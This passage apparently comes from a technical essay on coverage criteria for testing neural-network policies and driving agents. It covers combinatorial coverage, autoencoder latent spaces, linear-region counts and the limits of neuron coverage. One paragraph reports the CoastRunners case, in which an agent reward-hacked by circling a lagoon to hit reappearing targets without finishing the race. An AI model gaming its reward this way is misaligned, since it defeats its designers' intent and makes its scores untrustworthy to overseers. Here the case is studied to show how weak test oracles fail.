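Suppose a driving agent crashes only when the sun is low, the road is wet, a van has stopped just past a bend and another car is following closely. Each condition takes up one of the ten intervals on its own dimension. A pairwise array must contain all six pairs of these conditions, such as low sun with a wet road, but it can put the pairs in different tests, and the agent will then pass every test. A three-way array can likewise put the four triples in different tests, so both arrays can reach 100 per cent coverage without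 causing the crash. A random test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing all four conditions, so a campaign of 2,377 random tests has a 21 per cent chance of including them together. A four-way array is certain to do so, but it needs at least 10,000 tests, or about 50 hours.

The tester also has to know that four is enough. There is some reason to expect a small number in a hand-written program, because an `if` statement usually uses only a few variables. That reason doesn't apply to a policy network, where every neuron in the first layer can depend on all the inputs, so a failure could depend on slight shifts in twenty of them.

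Two further problems affect *t*-way coverage in a simulator like CARLA. The first is that some combinations are impossible, such as two vehicles in the same spot, and they lower the coverage score just as unreachable neurons do. Kang and colleagues consider it impractical to check every CARLA configuration for such conflicts, because feasibility depends on too many unstated constraints. The second problem is randomness. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes that testing each combination once may be inadequate when a model's outputs are random. The same is true when the simulator is random. If a configuration makes the agent crash in half of all runs, a single run has a 50 per cent chance of missing the problem. Five runs reduce that chance to about 3 per cent but require five times as many simulations.

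Testers can also ignore combinations and place each new test as far as possible from the earlier ones. This is easy in one dimension. Lin and colleagues give the example of tests at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 on a range from 0 to 1. The next test goes at 1, which is 0.3 from its nearest neighbour, and the one after that at 0.5. In many dimensions, finding the farthest point is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Their tool therefore picks a value for one dimension at a time. This makes choosing the next test practical, but the space is no smaller, and a few thousand points in 63 dimensions leave most of it empty however well a tool spreads them.

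### The part of the space an agent can reach

Another reply is that most of these cells don't matter because the agent will never encounter them. This is clearly true of images. Nearly all of the 10¹⁹⁷²⁸ possible pictures look like static on an untuned television, and no camera on a car will ever record them. The dSprites data set, which *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) uses in some of its experiments, shows how much smaller the set of relevant images can be. Its images are 64 by 64 pixels in black and white, so about 10¹²³³ are possible. But each one shows a single white figure and is fully determined by the figure's shape, size, rotation and two coordinates. With the steps that the data set uses, these five features have 737,280 combinations.

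If the policy and the simulator are deterministic, the starting configuration determines every later state. The states that can occur at step 100 of a CARLA episode therefore depend only on the 63 numbers that describe its start, however many pixels the agent receives. This reduces the exponent from tens of thousands to 63, which is still far too large, as the cell counts above show. The true figure may be lower, because episodes from different starts can converge. A walking robot may settle into the same gait from many starting poses, but a tester has to run the episodes to find that out. A later section covers a different approach, measuring which states an agent has visited.

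The reply is much weaker for the configuration space itself. The tester sets those 63 numbers directly, so every feasible configuration is reachable. Some configurations are more likely than others in real use, which is a good reason to test the likely ones first. But the tester must still choose a distribution and draw a limited number of configurations from it, which random testing already does.

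### Learned descriptions of the inputs

The five features in dSprites are known in advance. Most images come with no such list, so some researchers train a variational autoencoder to find one. It consists of two neural networks trained together. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, the latent variables, and the decoder produces an approximation of the image from that list. Training favours accurate reconstruction and pushes the latent variables towards independent normal distributions. A tester can then divide each variable's range into intervals of equal probability and count cells in this smaller space.

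Byun and Rayadurgam (2020) proposed this in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* under the name manifold combination coverage, where "manifold" refers to the low-dimensional surface on which realistic images are supposed to lie. They compressed images of handwritten digits into eight variables and divided each variable into three sections, which makes 3⁸ = 6,561 cells. They describe the choice of eight and three as arbitrary. Images of a single digit covered between 14 and 30 per cent of the cells, and images of all ten digits covered 83.6 per cent. Neuron coverage barely reflected this difference in content, at about 73.4 per cent for every single digit and 73.5 per cent for all ten together.

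The full set of 280,000 images, 28,000 per digit, covered only 83.6 per cent of the cells and left more than a thousand empty. If the cells were equally likely, about 61,000 random images should have filled them all. The latent variables therefore can't have been as independent and evenly spread as the method assumes, at least on these images. Some of the empty cells may be impossible to fill.

In their later paper, Byun and colleagues placed the boundaries so that the training images, rather than an ideal normal distribution, were spread evenly along each variable. They used seven variables with five or six sections each, which makes 78,125 or 279,936 cells. They then built test sets by going through a large pool of images in random order and keeping an image only if it filled a new cell. For the smallest of their three network designs, this is the share of selected tests that the network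 got wrong:

| Task | Random selection | Five sections | Six sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 11.0% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Small photographs | 11.4% | 11.7% | 11.5% |
| Steering angle from a dashboard camera | 16.0% | 34.5% | 46.7% |

Selecting by cells was worse than selecting at random on the first task, no better on the second and much better on the third. The steering pool came from different driving conditions than the training data, and Byun and colleagues think this favoured criteria that reward novelty. This result is encouraging for testers who expect an agent to meet unfamiliar conditions, but it comes from one data set, and the networks only predicted a steering angle for each picture and did not drive a car.

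More latent variables capture finer detail, but they also bring back the original problem. Dola and colleagues point out that the full grid for several of their data sets has around 10⁸¹ cells. Their own method, Input Distribution Coverage, therefore combines a learned description with *t*-way coverage. It has five main steps:

1. Discard any test image that a separate detector judges to be unlike the training data.
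2. Encode the remaining images, and ignore latent variables that hardly change from one image to another.
3. Discard images whose latent values are improbably close to, or far from, the centre of the distribution.
4. Cut each remaining variable into intervals of equal probability. Most of the experiments use 20.
5. Count the three-way combinations that appear, and divide by the number that are possible.

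A small worked example has five useful variables with four intervals each, so there are 20 values to cover when *t* = 1. One of the four test images is entirely black, so the detector rejects it. The other three cover 11 values, for a score of 55 per cent.

*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) showed that popular test-generation tools produce many invalid images, and that existing coverage measures don't distinguish these from valid ones. Without the detector to filter them out, a tester who maximizes coverage may therefore collect many invalid images.

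Some of the good results that Dola and colleagues report are less informative than they look. They found rank correlations of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of misclassified images. But each test set contained the previous one plus some new images, so neither coverage nor the number of mistakes could fall. Two quantities that only rise will have a rank correlation close to 1 whether or not they are related. Their dSprites experiment is more convincing. In 585 of 750 comparisons, adding images with a new feature raised coverage more than adding about nine times as many images without one. This supports the claim that coverage reflects variety, although it doesn't show that more varied tests find more faults.

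The score also depends on which autoencoder the tester uses. For the same set of small photographs, four autoencoders produced 11, 11, 25 and 63 useful variables. With 20 intervals per variable, the number of three-way combinations ranges from 1.3 million to 318 million before the impossible ones are removed.

All of this work concerns networks that process single images, and there are several obstacles to using it on agents. One is that the detectors are slow. The most accurate one that Dola and colleagues tried took about 1.1 seconds per photograph, so running it on every observation in a 200-step episode would take about 220 seconds. A faster detector took 0.19 seconds per photograph, or 38 seconds per episode. A whole CARLA test takes about 18 seconds, though the comparison is rough because the hardware differed.

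More seriously, the detector may remove the wrong inputs. An image that looks nothing like the training data may not be a picture of anything, so a classifier's mistake on it hardly matters. But an observation from a simulator comes from a situation the agent actually reached. If a walking robot stumbles into a posture it never met in training, the tester wants to know what happens next, but a filter for unfamiliar inputs could delete that part of the episode.

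A learned description can't shrink the configuration space much either. Images compress well because neighbouring pixels are closely related. When a tester draws 63 settings independently, the settings are unrelated, so an autoencoder that reduced them to ten numbers would lose information.

A similar gap exists when a tool generates tests rather than measuring them. *CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) builds a covering array over the latent variables and decodes its rows into images to produce a varied test set for a classifier. For an agent, this method has the same drawback as the linear programs Sun and colleagues used, because the tester can set only the start of an episode.

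### Why counting action sequences overstates the problem

A single deterministic policy produces only one action sequence from each start. The 3²⁰⁰ sequences possible across all policies in Mountain Car, a toy task, therefore overstate how hard it is to test one such policy.

The two-line policy that pushes in the direction of motion shows how much smaller the relevant number is. From anywhere in Gymnasium's default starting range, it pushes right, then left, then right again until the car reaches the flag. The whole sequence is determined by three steps: the two at which the policy changes direction and the one at which the car arrives. There are about 1.3 million ways to choose three steps out of 200, so the policy can produce at most that many sequences. The real number must be lower, because the starting position determines all three steps. A trained network may change direction more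 often, but its behaviour still depends on one number, the starting position, which a tester can sample 626,885 times in 12 hours.

The number of possible episodes grows again if the policy picks its actions at random, the simulator adds random events, or the tester interferes during the episode. A gust of wind that either blows or doesn't at each of 200 steps allows 2²⁰⁰ different episodes from the same start, about 10⁶⁰. Fixing the simulator's random key makes each episode repeatable but no easier to cover, because neighbouring keys produce unrelated gusts and there is no sensible way to divide the keys into intervals.

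Without such randomness, the number of configuration dimensions predicts the difficulty of coverage better than episode length does. Doubling the length of a CARLA episode might double the time per test, but adding a setting with ten intervals multiplies the number of cells by ten.

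## What it costs to cover a network's activation patterns

Activation patterns divide the input space in a way that depends only on the network, whereas the number of cells in an input grid depends on how many intervals the tester chooses. A policy with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units has 512 units that can each be on or off, so there are 2⁵¹² conceivable patterns, or about 10¹⁵⁴. Far fewer can occur, but there are still too many to cover once the network has more than a few inputs.

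### Patterns as regions

The network is linear on each region of inputs that share a pattern, because once we know which units are on, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds. In the three-unit policy from earlier, the sum of the later unit *d* is *x* − *v* + 0.1 everywhere in state A's region and 0.6 − *v* everywhere in state B's.

The first-layer units *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃ switch along the straight lines *x* + *v* = 0, *x* = *v* and *v* = 0.5. These lines cut the plane into seven regions, so seven of the eight patterns occur somewhere. The eighth, (0, 1, 1), is impossible because it requires both *x* > *v* > 0.5 and *x* + *v* ≤ 0. Only four of the seven regions have any area inside the square of valid inputs.

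The line where *d* switches is bent because *d*'s sum follows a different formula in each region. The line runs level at *v* = 0.6 from the left edge to *x* = 0.6, then climbs to *v* = 0.8 at the right edge. It splits two of the four regions, so the square now has six regions, compared with 16 conceivable patterns for four units.

### Counting regions for one layer

In *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks*, Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013) reduced the count for a single hidden layer to the old geometry problem of how many regions *n* hyperplanes divide a space into. A hyperplane is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and so on.

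The first line divides the plane into two regions. The second line crosses the first once, which cuts the second into two pieces, and each piece splits one region. The third line is cut into up to three pieces, so it adds up to three regions. After *n* lines there are at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + *n*) regions, or 32,897 for 256 lines.

The same argument works with *d* inputs. Earlier hyperplanes cut a new one into pieces, and the new hyperplane is itself a space of *d* − 1 dimensions. If *R*(*n*, *d*) is the largest possible number of regions, then

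*R*(*n*, *d*) = *R*(*n* − 1, *d*) + *R*(*n* − 1, *d* − 1)

and the solution is

*R*(*n*, *d*) = C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *d*)

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* units out of *n*. Randomly chosen hyperplanes reach this maximum. Parallel lines, or three lines through one point, make fewer regions. With 256 units and 15 inputs, the sum is about 7 × 10²³. That is a tiny fraction of 2²⁵⁶, which is about 10⁷⁷, but it is no use to a tester who can run a few hundred thousand episodes.

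### Deeper networks in theory and after training

A second layer can split every region of the first. Inside one first-layer region, the boundaries of the second-layer units are flat, so 256 units cut it into at most *R*(256, *d*) pieces, and the two layers together make at most *R*(256, *d*)² regions. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) proved that the largest possible number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with their width.

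That result describes networks whose weights someone has chosen to make as many regions as possible. For more typical weights, Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, derived a much lower figure. With random weights, the average number of regions is roughly

(number of neurons)ᵈ / *d*!

however the neurons are arranged in layers. A deep network can exceed this only if many of its units switch on and off repeatedly as the input moves in one direction. Random weights rarely produce such oscillation, and training doesn't seem to add much.

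| Inputs | One layer of 256, maximum | Two layers of 256, upper limit | Two layers of 256, typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32,897 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 131,000 |
| 4 | 178 million | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.9 billion |
| 8 | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁹ | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 15 | 7 × 10²³ | 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 3 × 10²⁸ |

Hanin and Rolnick proved only an upper bound of this form, with a constant that depends on the network's gradients and biases and is not guaranteed to stay small during training. Their evidence on trained networks is experimental. In networks learning to read handwritten digits, they counted regions on flat two-dimensional slices of the input space. The count started near half the square of the number of neurons and changed little over 20 rounds of training. They also trained a 96-neuron network to memorize random labels for random points, a task where having many regions helps. The formula predicts 4,608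 regions for that network, and the count never grew by more than a small factor during training.

These experiments counted regions along lines and planes, so the figures for 8 and 15 inputs are extrapolations. The figure for 15 inputs is about 19 orders of magnitude below the upper limit. If it is right, a tester still couldn't cover the patterns, because feeding the network one input per region, at a million inputs a second, would take about 10¹⁵ years.

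Covering most of the activation patterns that occur in a task may be realistic when the network has only two inputs, as in Mountain Car. Random testing ran 626,885 episodes of Mountain Car in 12 hours, several times the number of regions in a typical two-layer policy (131,000). Here *d* is the number of values the network receives at each step, not the number of settings a tester controls.

### Patterns along an agent's path

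The agent may never enter most of these regions. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, counted the regions that agents cross during episodes. They trained policies of 32 to 192 neurons, in one to four layers, on four simulated movement tasks, such as making a two-legged "cheetah" run. They joined successive states with straight lines and recorded every change of activation pattern along those lines.

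The researchers expected training to pack regions more densely where the agent spends its time, since more regions would allow finer control, but the effect was modest. The number of region crossings along a fixed path from the finished policy rose by about 50 per cent during training. Crossings also increased along the agent's current paths at each stage of training, but those paths grew longer and the density of regions fell. Paths produced by random actions ended up with a similar density. The results were broadly similar for a second training algorithm and for a lunar-landing task without a repeating gait.

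This means that the part of the state space the agent usually visits isn't noticeably simpler or more complicated than the rest. Longer episodes may not add many new patterns, because an agent with a regular gait keeps returning to regions it has already visited. A coverage tool would record fewer patterns than Cohan and colleagues did, because they also counted patterns at points between successive states, which the network never receives as input.

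An episode of 300 steps produces at most 300 patterns, so a million such episodes produce at most 300 million. A network with 15 inputs and two layers of 256 units typically has about 10²⁰ times as many patterns in total. The share of *reachable* patterns covered could be far higher, but calculating it would require knowing how many patterns the agent can reach.

### Finding an input for one element

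Covering one particular missing pattern is easier than covering all of them. Once the state of every unit is fixed, each unit contributes one linear inequality, such as *x* − *v* > 0 for *h*₂ to be on. For the 512-unit policy, this gives 512 inequalities in *d* unknowns. Linear programming can find a solution or prove that none exists, and its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

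Covering a single neuron can be much harder than covering a full activation pattern, even though it has fewer requirements. To cover a second-layer neuron, an input must turn it on, but the 256 first-layer units can have any pattern. Each pattern gives a separate linear program, and with 15 inputs there can be 7 × 10²³ of them. Good solvers can rule out many patterns at once, but the general problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed answer is quick to check, but no known method finds one efficiently in every case.

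A logic puzzle shows where the difficulty comes from. The puzzle asks for yes-or-no values that satisfy a list of conditions such as "*a* or not *b* or *c*", and it is a standard NP-complete problem. To turn it into a network, let each input lie between 0 (no) and 1 (yes):

1. For the condition above, add a first-layer unit relu(*b* − *a* − *c*). On yes-or-no inputs, it outputs 1 if they break the condition and 0 if they satisfy it.
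2. For each input, add units that compute *a* − relu(2*a* − 1). This is 0 when *a* is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so it penalizes answers of "maybe".
3. Add a second-layer unit that subtracts the sum of all these quantities from 0.1.

The last neuron can turn on only if some input has values close to 0 or 1 that nearly satisfy every condition. Rounding those values solves the puzzle. A fast way to decide whether any given neuron can turn on would therefore also solve every puzzle of this kind quickly.

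The difficulty again depends on the number of inputs. With two inputs, the first layer has at most 32,897 patterns. A laptop can run that many small linear programs, so a tester could find out exactly which second-layer neurons of a Mountain Car policy can turn on. The same procedure is impossible with 15 inputs.

### The search for pairs of neurons

Sign-sign coverage and its relatives seem to offer a compromise. Two layers of 256 units have 2⁵¹² conceivable activation patterns but only 65,536 pairs of units with one from each layer. Most of the computation goes into searching for the two inputs that cover each pair.

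In *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues avoid the exponential search by starting from a known input. They use a linear program to look for a nearby input with the same activation pattern in the relevant part of the network, except for the signs that have to change. On small digit classifiers, each solver call took 0.49 to 0.94 seconds, with longer times for deeper layers.

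Their tenth network has 378 hidden neurons and about 23,600 pairs, counting from the first hidden layer to the output. One solver call per pair would take about 4.8 hours in total. In that time, random testing at Kang and colleagues' speed would run about 170,000 episodes of BipedalWalker, though the hardware differed. It would run only about 950 in CARLA, so the solver's running time matters less when the simulator is slow.

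The estimate of one call per pair is also optimistic. Sun and colleagues write that the linear program returns a pair of inputs whenever one exists, but that can hold only for the activation pattern it starts from. If the call fails, another starting input might still work, and the tester has to try again without knowing whether any will.

Two shortcuts reduce the computation, but both make the testing less thorough. Sun and colleagues found that keeping only the ten strongest connections into each neuron in the later layer gave similar coverage. For two layers of 256 units, this would reduce the neuron pairs to test from 65,536 to 2,560 but leave the weaker connections untested. For large networks and those with smooth activation functions such as tanh, they replace the linear program with a gradient search, which may fail to find suitable test inputs even when they exist.

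Measuring these criteria on an existing test set takes less computation than generating tests, but it can still take a lot because the criteria apply to pairs of tests. Usman and colleagues' tool handles them in a separate module for this reason. Comparing every pair takes about 50 million comparisons for 10,000 images, and about 2 × 10¹² for all the steps in 10,000 episodes of 200 steps each. Looking up stored patterns that differ in one neuron would avoid most of these comparisons.

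### Inputs that an agent can reach

For an agent, an input that covers the missing element must also be a state that occurs in an episode. A solver can keep each number within its valid range and still produce a state that no episode reaches. In Mountain Car, for example, the valid positions and velocities form a rectangle, part of which ordinary episodes can't reach. If a neuron turns on only in that part, the solver will find an input that activates it, but no ordinary test will cover the neuron.

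The tester could add the episode to the constraints. Checking whether the car can reach a given region within 200 steps would then require 200 linked copies of the policy, one per step, or 102,400 units instead of 512. It would also require the equations of motion. Mountain Car's equations contain a cosine, so a linear program can represent them only approximately. A driving simulator may not offer usable equations.

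The tester can also start the episode directly in the state the solver found. Some simulators allow this, and in Mountain Car it means setting two numbers. The test then covers the missing element, but if the agent fails, the tester still doesn't know whether the failure could happen in use.

### A percentage of an unknown total

Coverage of activation patterns can be calculated as a percentage of several different totals. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, identify six definitions of a linear region in common use. One of their examples, a network with six hidden neurons, has seven regions if every activation pattern counts, five if a region must have some area, and three if neighbouring regions with the same linear function count as one. Tests that reach three patterns would score 43 per cent with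 the first total and 60 per cent with the second.

Stargalla and colleagues prove that exact counting is #P-hard under all six definitions, even for networks with one hidden layer. A fast general method would therefore also solve a large class of counting problems that have no known fast solution. Under standard assumptions, no fast general method can even roughly approximate the count for networks with two or more hidden layers.

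Hardness results concern the worst case, and a particular network may be easier. For one hidden layer with hyperplanes in general position, the formula for *R*(*n*, *d*) gives the total number of regions. But that total covers the whole input space, including invalid inputs. The three-unit policy has seven regions in the plane, but only four have any area in its valid square, and an agent may be able to reach even fewer.

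Criteria based on neuron pairs avoid this counting problem by dividing by every pair, including impossible ones. Sun and colleagues' tenth network reached 86.7 per cent sign-sign coverage, which leaves about 3,100 pairs uncovered. The test set is complete if all of these pairs are impossible, but the search missed more than one pair in eight if all are possible. The score is the same in both cases, so a rule such as "stop at 90 per cent" has no clear meaning.

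Comparisons on the same network are safer. If one test set covers 4,000 patterns and another covers 3,000, the first covers a third more, whatever the total is. Coverage guidance doesn't need the total either, since a fuzzer only has to check whether a pattern is new. But in a network with 10²⁸ regions, nearly every new state may produce a new pattern, and a fuzzer that keeps every input that does so would discard very little.

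## Why exercised neurons do not show correct behaviour

Full coverage is worth paying for only if it makes hidden faults less likely. For ordinary programs, the reason to expect this is an argument with four premises:

1. A fault sits in some element of the program, such as a statement or a condition.
2. A test that exercises this element can trigger the fault.
3. Different behaviours exercise different elements, so covering more elements means trying out more behaviours.
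4. When a test triggers a fault, the tester notices.

All four have exceptions, but they hold often enough for coverage to be useful. Pei and colleagues give the example of a program that misbehaves only when its input is 0xdeadbeef. A random 32-bit input has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being that number, but a coverage report lists the branch that never ran, so a programmer can read its condition and write the missing test.

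An image classifier might have one neuron that detects noses and another that detects the colour red. Few pictures contain a red nose, so random tests may never reveal that the network mistakes a clown for a car. Neuron coverage wouldn't reveal it either, because an ordinary face and a red car are enough to cover both neurons.

### A driving policy to check by hand

We can test the premises on the three-unit network from the earlier sections once it has a task. Suppose it drives a car along a short road, where *x* is how far the car has come and *v* is its speed. At *x* = 0.6 there is a bend, which the car must take at a speed below 0.5. The hidden units are still relu(*x* + *v*), relu(*x* − *v*) and relu(*v* − 0.5), and the output is a single score:

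*s* = 0.1*h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃

The car speeds up if *s* is positive and brakes if it is negative. States A and B are the same as before, and F and G are new:

| State | *x* | *v* | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | *s* | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.48 | speed up |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.29 | brake |
| F | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.13 | speed up |
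| G | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.16 | brake |

### Faults without a location

People write every line of an ordinary program, so a programmer can usually trace a wrong result to code that someone wrote or left out. In a trained policy, people write only the training program, which then sets the network's weights. A mistake in the training program has no particular location in the finished network.

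For *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*, Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (2021) looked for such mistakes in 761 posts and bug reports from two websites for programmers, and ended up with 27 faulty programs and 11 types of fault. In one case, an agent for Cart Pole got stuck at a low reward because its developer had forgotten exploration, which means making the agent sometimes act at random during training to find out what other actions lead to. The fix was a few lines of code that choose a random action with a probability that halves every 30 episodes. Those lines run only during training, so no test of the finished agent can cover them, and the missing exploration does not correspond to any particular neuron in the finished network.

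We cannot always locate a fault by finding which weight to change to repair it, because changing any one of several weights may work. Suppose training had given *h*₃ an output weight of −0.3 instead of −1. The score in state G would then be 0.14 − 0.09 = 0.05, and the car would speed up into the bend. We can repair this weak-braking policy either by restoring the −1 or by reducing the output weight of *h*₁ from 0.1 to 0.03. Both repairs produce the right action in all four states, so there is no fact about which weight is faulty.

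Pei and colleagues defend the comparison between neurons and statements by citing evidence that each neuron tends to extract its own feature of the input, independently of the others. They concede in a footnote that one can't always match a neuron to a particular feature. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, reject the comparison, arguing that the outputs of neurons in the same layer are so entangled that the smallest meaningful unit is the whole layer.

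### Exercising a neuron without triggering the fault

A faulty line of code must run before it can compute a wrong value. A neural network, by contrast, computes every neuron's output for every input, so every neuron takes part in every decision. Whether a neuron counts as exercised depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, state B does not cover *h*₃, whose output there is 0.4. Yet the car brakes in that state only because of *h*₃, since the score would be +0.11 without it. Yuan and colleagues make the general point that a neuron that counts as "unactivated" can still affect the prediction.

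This problem is smaller at a threshold of 0, because a neuron whose output is 0 contributes nothing to later layers. Even then, a faulty neuron may be off when it should be on. If *h*₃ were relu(*v* − 0.8), it would be off in state G and the car would again speed up into the bend, so the test would fail without exercising the faulty neuron.

Exercising a neuron is also not enough to show that the policy behaves correctly. With the weak-braking policy, states A and B still turn on all three units, and the car does the right thing in both, although the score in state B is only −0.01. A tester would record full neuron coverage and no failures, even though this policy never brakes at *x* = 0.6, whatever the speed.

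Programs have this problem too. The function with `and` typed instead of `or` passes a test in which both conditions are true. Engineers responded with criteria such as MC/DC, which require more tests of each decision. Requiring more activation patterns, the natural equivalent for a network, doesn't help here because B and G have the same pattern.

### Different behaviour from the same neurons

A programmer writes a branch because two situations call for different treatment, so taking both sides of the branch tends to produce different behaviour. The boundaries between activation patterns have no such purpose. With the weak-braking policy, the score throughout the region that contains B and G is

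*s* = 0.1*x* − 0.2*v* + 0.15

which is zero along the line *v* = 0.75 + 0.5*x*. The car brakes above this line and speeds up below it, so two opposite actions share one pattern. The reverse also happens. In the original policy, *h*₃ turns on at *v* = 0.5, but a car at *x* = 0.2 does not start braking until its speed exceeds about 0.58.

Pei and colleagues found some connection between behaviour and active neurons. They ran pairs of handwritten digits through LeNet-5, where about 84 of the 268 neurons were active for a typical image. Two images of the same digit had 74.2 active neurons in common on average, and images of different digits had 45.9. But this means that inputs requiring different answers still shared more than half of their active neurons, and a tester needs to separate right answers from wrong ones, often for inputs that look much alike.

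Yuan and colleagues plotted the outputs of a layer with only two neurons and found that images of the digit 1 alone completed neuron coverage of that layer. They also point out that if the whole cloud of outputs for the digit 7 were rotated by 90 degrees, existing criteria would hardly register the change, although the network would be treating those images quite differently. *NPC* (2022) also questions whether activating one more neuron leads to any new decision. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) provides some direct evidence against stopping at full coverage, reporting that unusual behaviour kept appearing after neuron coverage had reached 100 per cent. For agents, *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) cites three studies which suggest that neuron coverage may be a poor guide for generating tests.

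### When nobody notices the fault

For many programs, a specification defines the correct output. Pei and colleagues had no such specification for their networks, so they compared several networks trained for the same task and treated disagreement as a sign that at least one was wrong. This works when each input has one right answer, as in classifying pictures of digits.

An agent often has several acceptable actions. One good driver brakes early and gently before a bend, and another brakes late and hard. Their actions would differ in many states, but both would take the bend safely. Trujillo and colleagues note that agents have a range of correct behaviours, some closer to optimal than others, and that there is no "ground truth" to compare them with. Lyu (2023), in *Towards Building Reliable AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes the lack of an oracle for single control decisions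 as an open problem.

Testers usually judge the whole episode, while neuron coverage counts the neurons activated at each step. An agent can make a bad decision, recover by luck and pass. The neurons active during the bad decision then count as covered by a passing test.

An agent can also pass a test by a wide or narrow margin. Tools for testing control systems often compute a number called robustness, which is positive when the system meets its specification and negative when it violates it. For the bend, we can use the speed limit minus the car's speed. A car in state A has a robustness of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and a car in state G has −0.3. Testers can use robustness to see which passing tests came close to failing. Neuron coverage doesn't measure this margin, so it can't show whether an episode passed by 0.01 or by 0.3.

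An agent may also earn a high reward in a way its designers never intended. In the 2016 post *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent they had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, catching fire and ramming other boats, without finishing the race. It scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players. Every one of these episodes passes if the oracle is a minimum score and fails if the oracle requires the boat to finish, but the neuron coverage is the same under both oracles.

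### Changing behaviour without changing coverage

Two small changes to the driving policy show that behaviour and coverage can each change without the other.

The first is to reverse the signs of the output weights, so that the score becomes −0.1*h*₁ − *h*₂ + *h*₃. The car now brakes in states A and F and speeds up in B and G. The hidden units' outputs on any given state stay the same, and so does every coverage score computed from them. Even the sign-sign coverage that Sun and colleagues proposed stays the same when it includes pairs of a hidden unit and the output, because two states that gave the output opposite signs before the reversal still do afterwards.

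In an episode with many decisions, the reversed policy would soon reach different states, which could raise or lower its coverage. But coverage need not change if an episode consists of one decision, such as turning left or right at a fork, because the original and reversed policies receive the same input.

The weak-braking policy is a more serious problem for coverage than the reversed driver. The reversed driver fails so quickly that any reasonable oracle would catch it, and swapping the two return values in the Mountain Car program also left coverage complete. Both policies have the same hidden layer as the original, but the weak-braking policy passes some tests that achieve full neuron coverage.

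### Changing coverage without changing behaviour

Multiplying the input weights and bias of *h*₁ by 0.1 and its output weight by 10 gives the opposite result. The unit becomes relu(0.1*x* + 0.1*v*), and its output weight rises from 0.1 to 1. Since relu(0.1*z*) = 0.1 relu(*z*), the two changes cancel, and the policy chooses the same action as before for every input. But the outputs of *h*₁ in states A and B are now 0.08 and 0.11 instead of 0.8 and 1.1, so neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.5 falls from 1/3 to 0.

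We could also raise coverage to 3/3 at the same threshold by leaving *h*₁ alone, multiplying the inputs of *h*₂ and *h*₃ by 10, and dividing their output weights by 10. The agent's behaviour doesn't determine these scales, so networks that behave alike can have different ones. This may partly explain why two teams reported such different coverage for LeNet-1 on the same images.

Some criteria avoid the problem. The table gives the scores for states A and B under both changes, using the narrower training ranges for boundary coverage. The last row is Neural Coverage, which Yuan and colleagues propose in place of neuron coverage. It has no threshold. For each layer, it adds up the absolute covariances of all pairs of neurons, including each neuron with itself, and divides the sum by the square of the number of neurons.

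| Criterion | Original | Output weights reversed | *h*₁ scaled by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, *t* = 0 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Neuron coverage, *t* = 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0/3 |
| The same, with outputs rescaled within the layer | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Multisection, *k* = 4 | 6/12 | 6/12 | 6/12 |
| Boundary | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Top-1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Activation patterns | 2/8 | 2/8 | 2/8 |
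| Neural Coverage | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.019 |

Shrinking *h*₁ does not change multisection and boundary coverage, which Ma and colleagues calibrate on training data, as long as the tester records the ranges again for the rescaled network. The recorded range of *h*₁ then shrinks by the same factor as its outputs. Criteria that depend only on whether a unit is on or off also stay the same, because multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign. Rescaling outputs within a layer, as Pei and colleagues do, doesn't solve the problem. When *h*₁ shrinks, *h*₂ and *h*₃ become the largest outputs in their layer, and coverage goes up instead of down.

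No criterion in the table responds to the reversal. The neuron path coverage that *NPC* proposes would not respond either in a network with one output per action. As Guo and colleagues describe it, this criterion traces each decision back to the neurons that contributed most to it, so it does depend on the output weights. But in such a network our reversal amounts to swapping the two outputs. The winning output has the same incoming weights as the previous winner, so the decision traces back to the same neurons. Calibration removes an arbitrary choice of scale, but neither calibration nor tracing provides information about what the agent should have done.

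### Order, duration and drift

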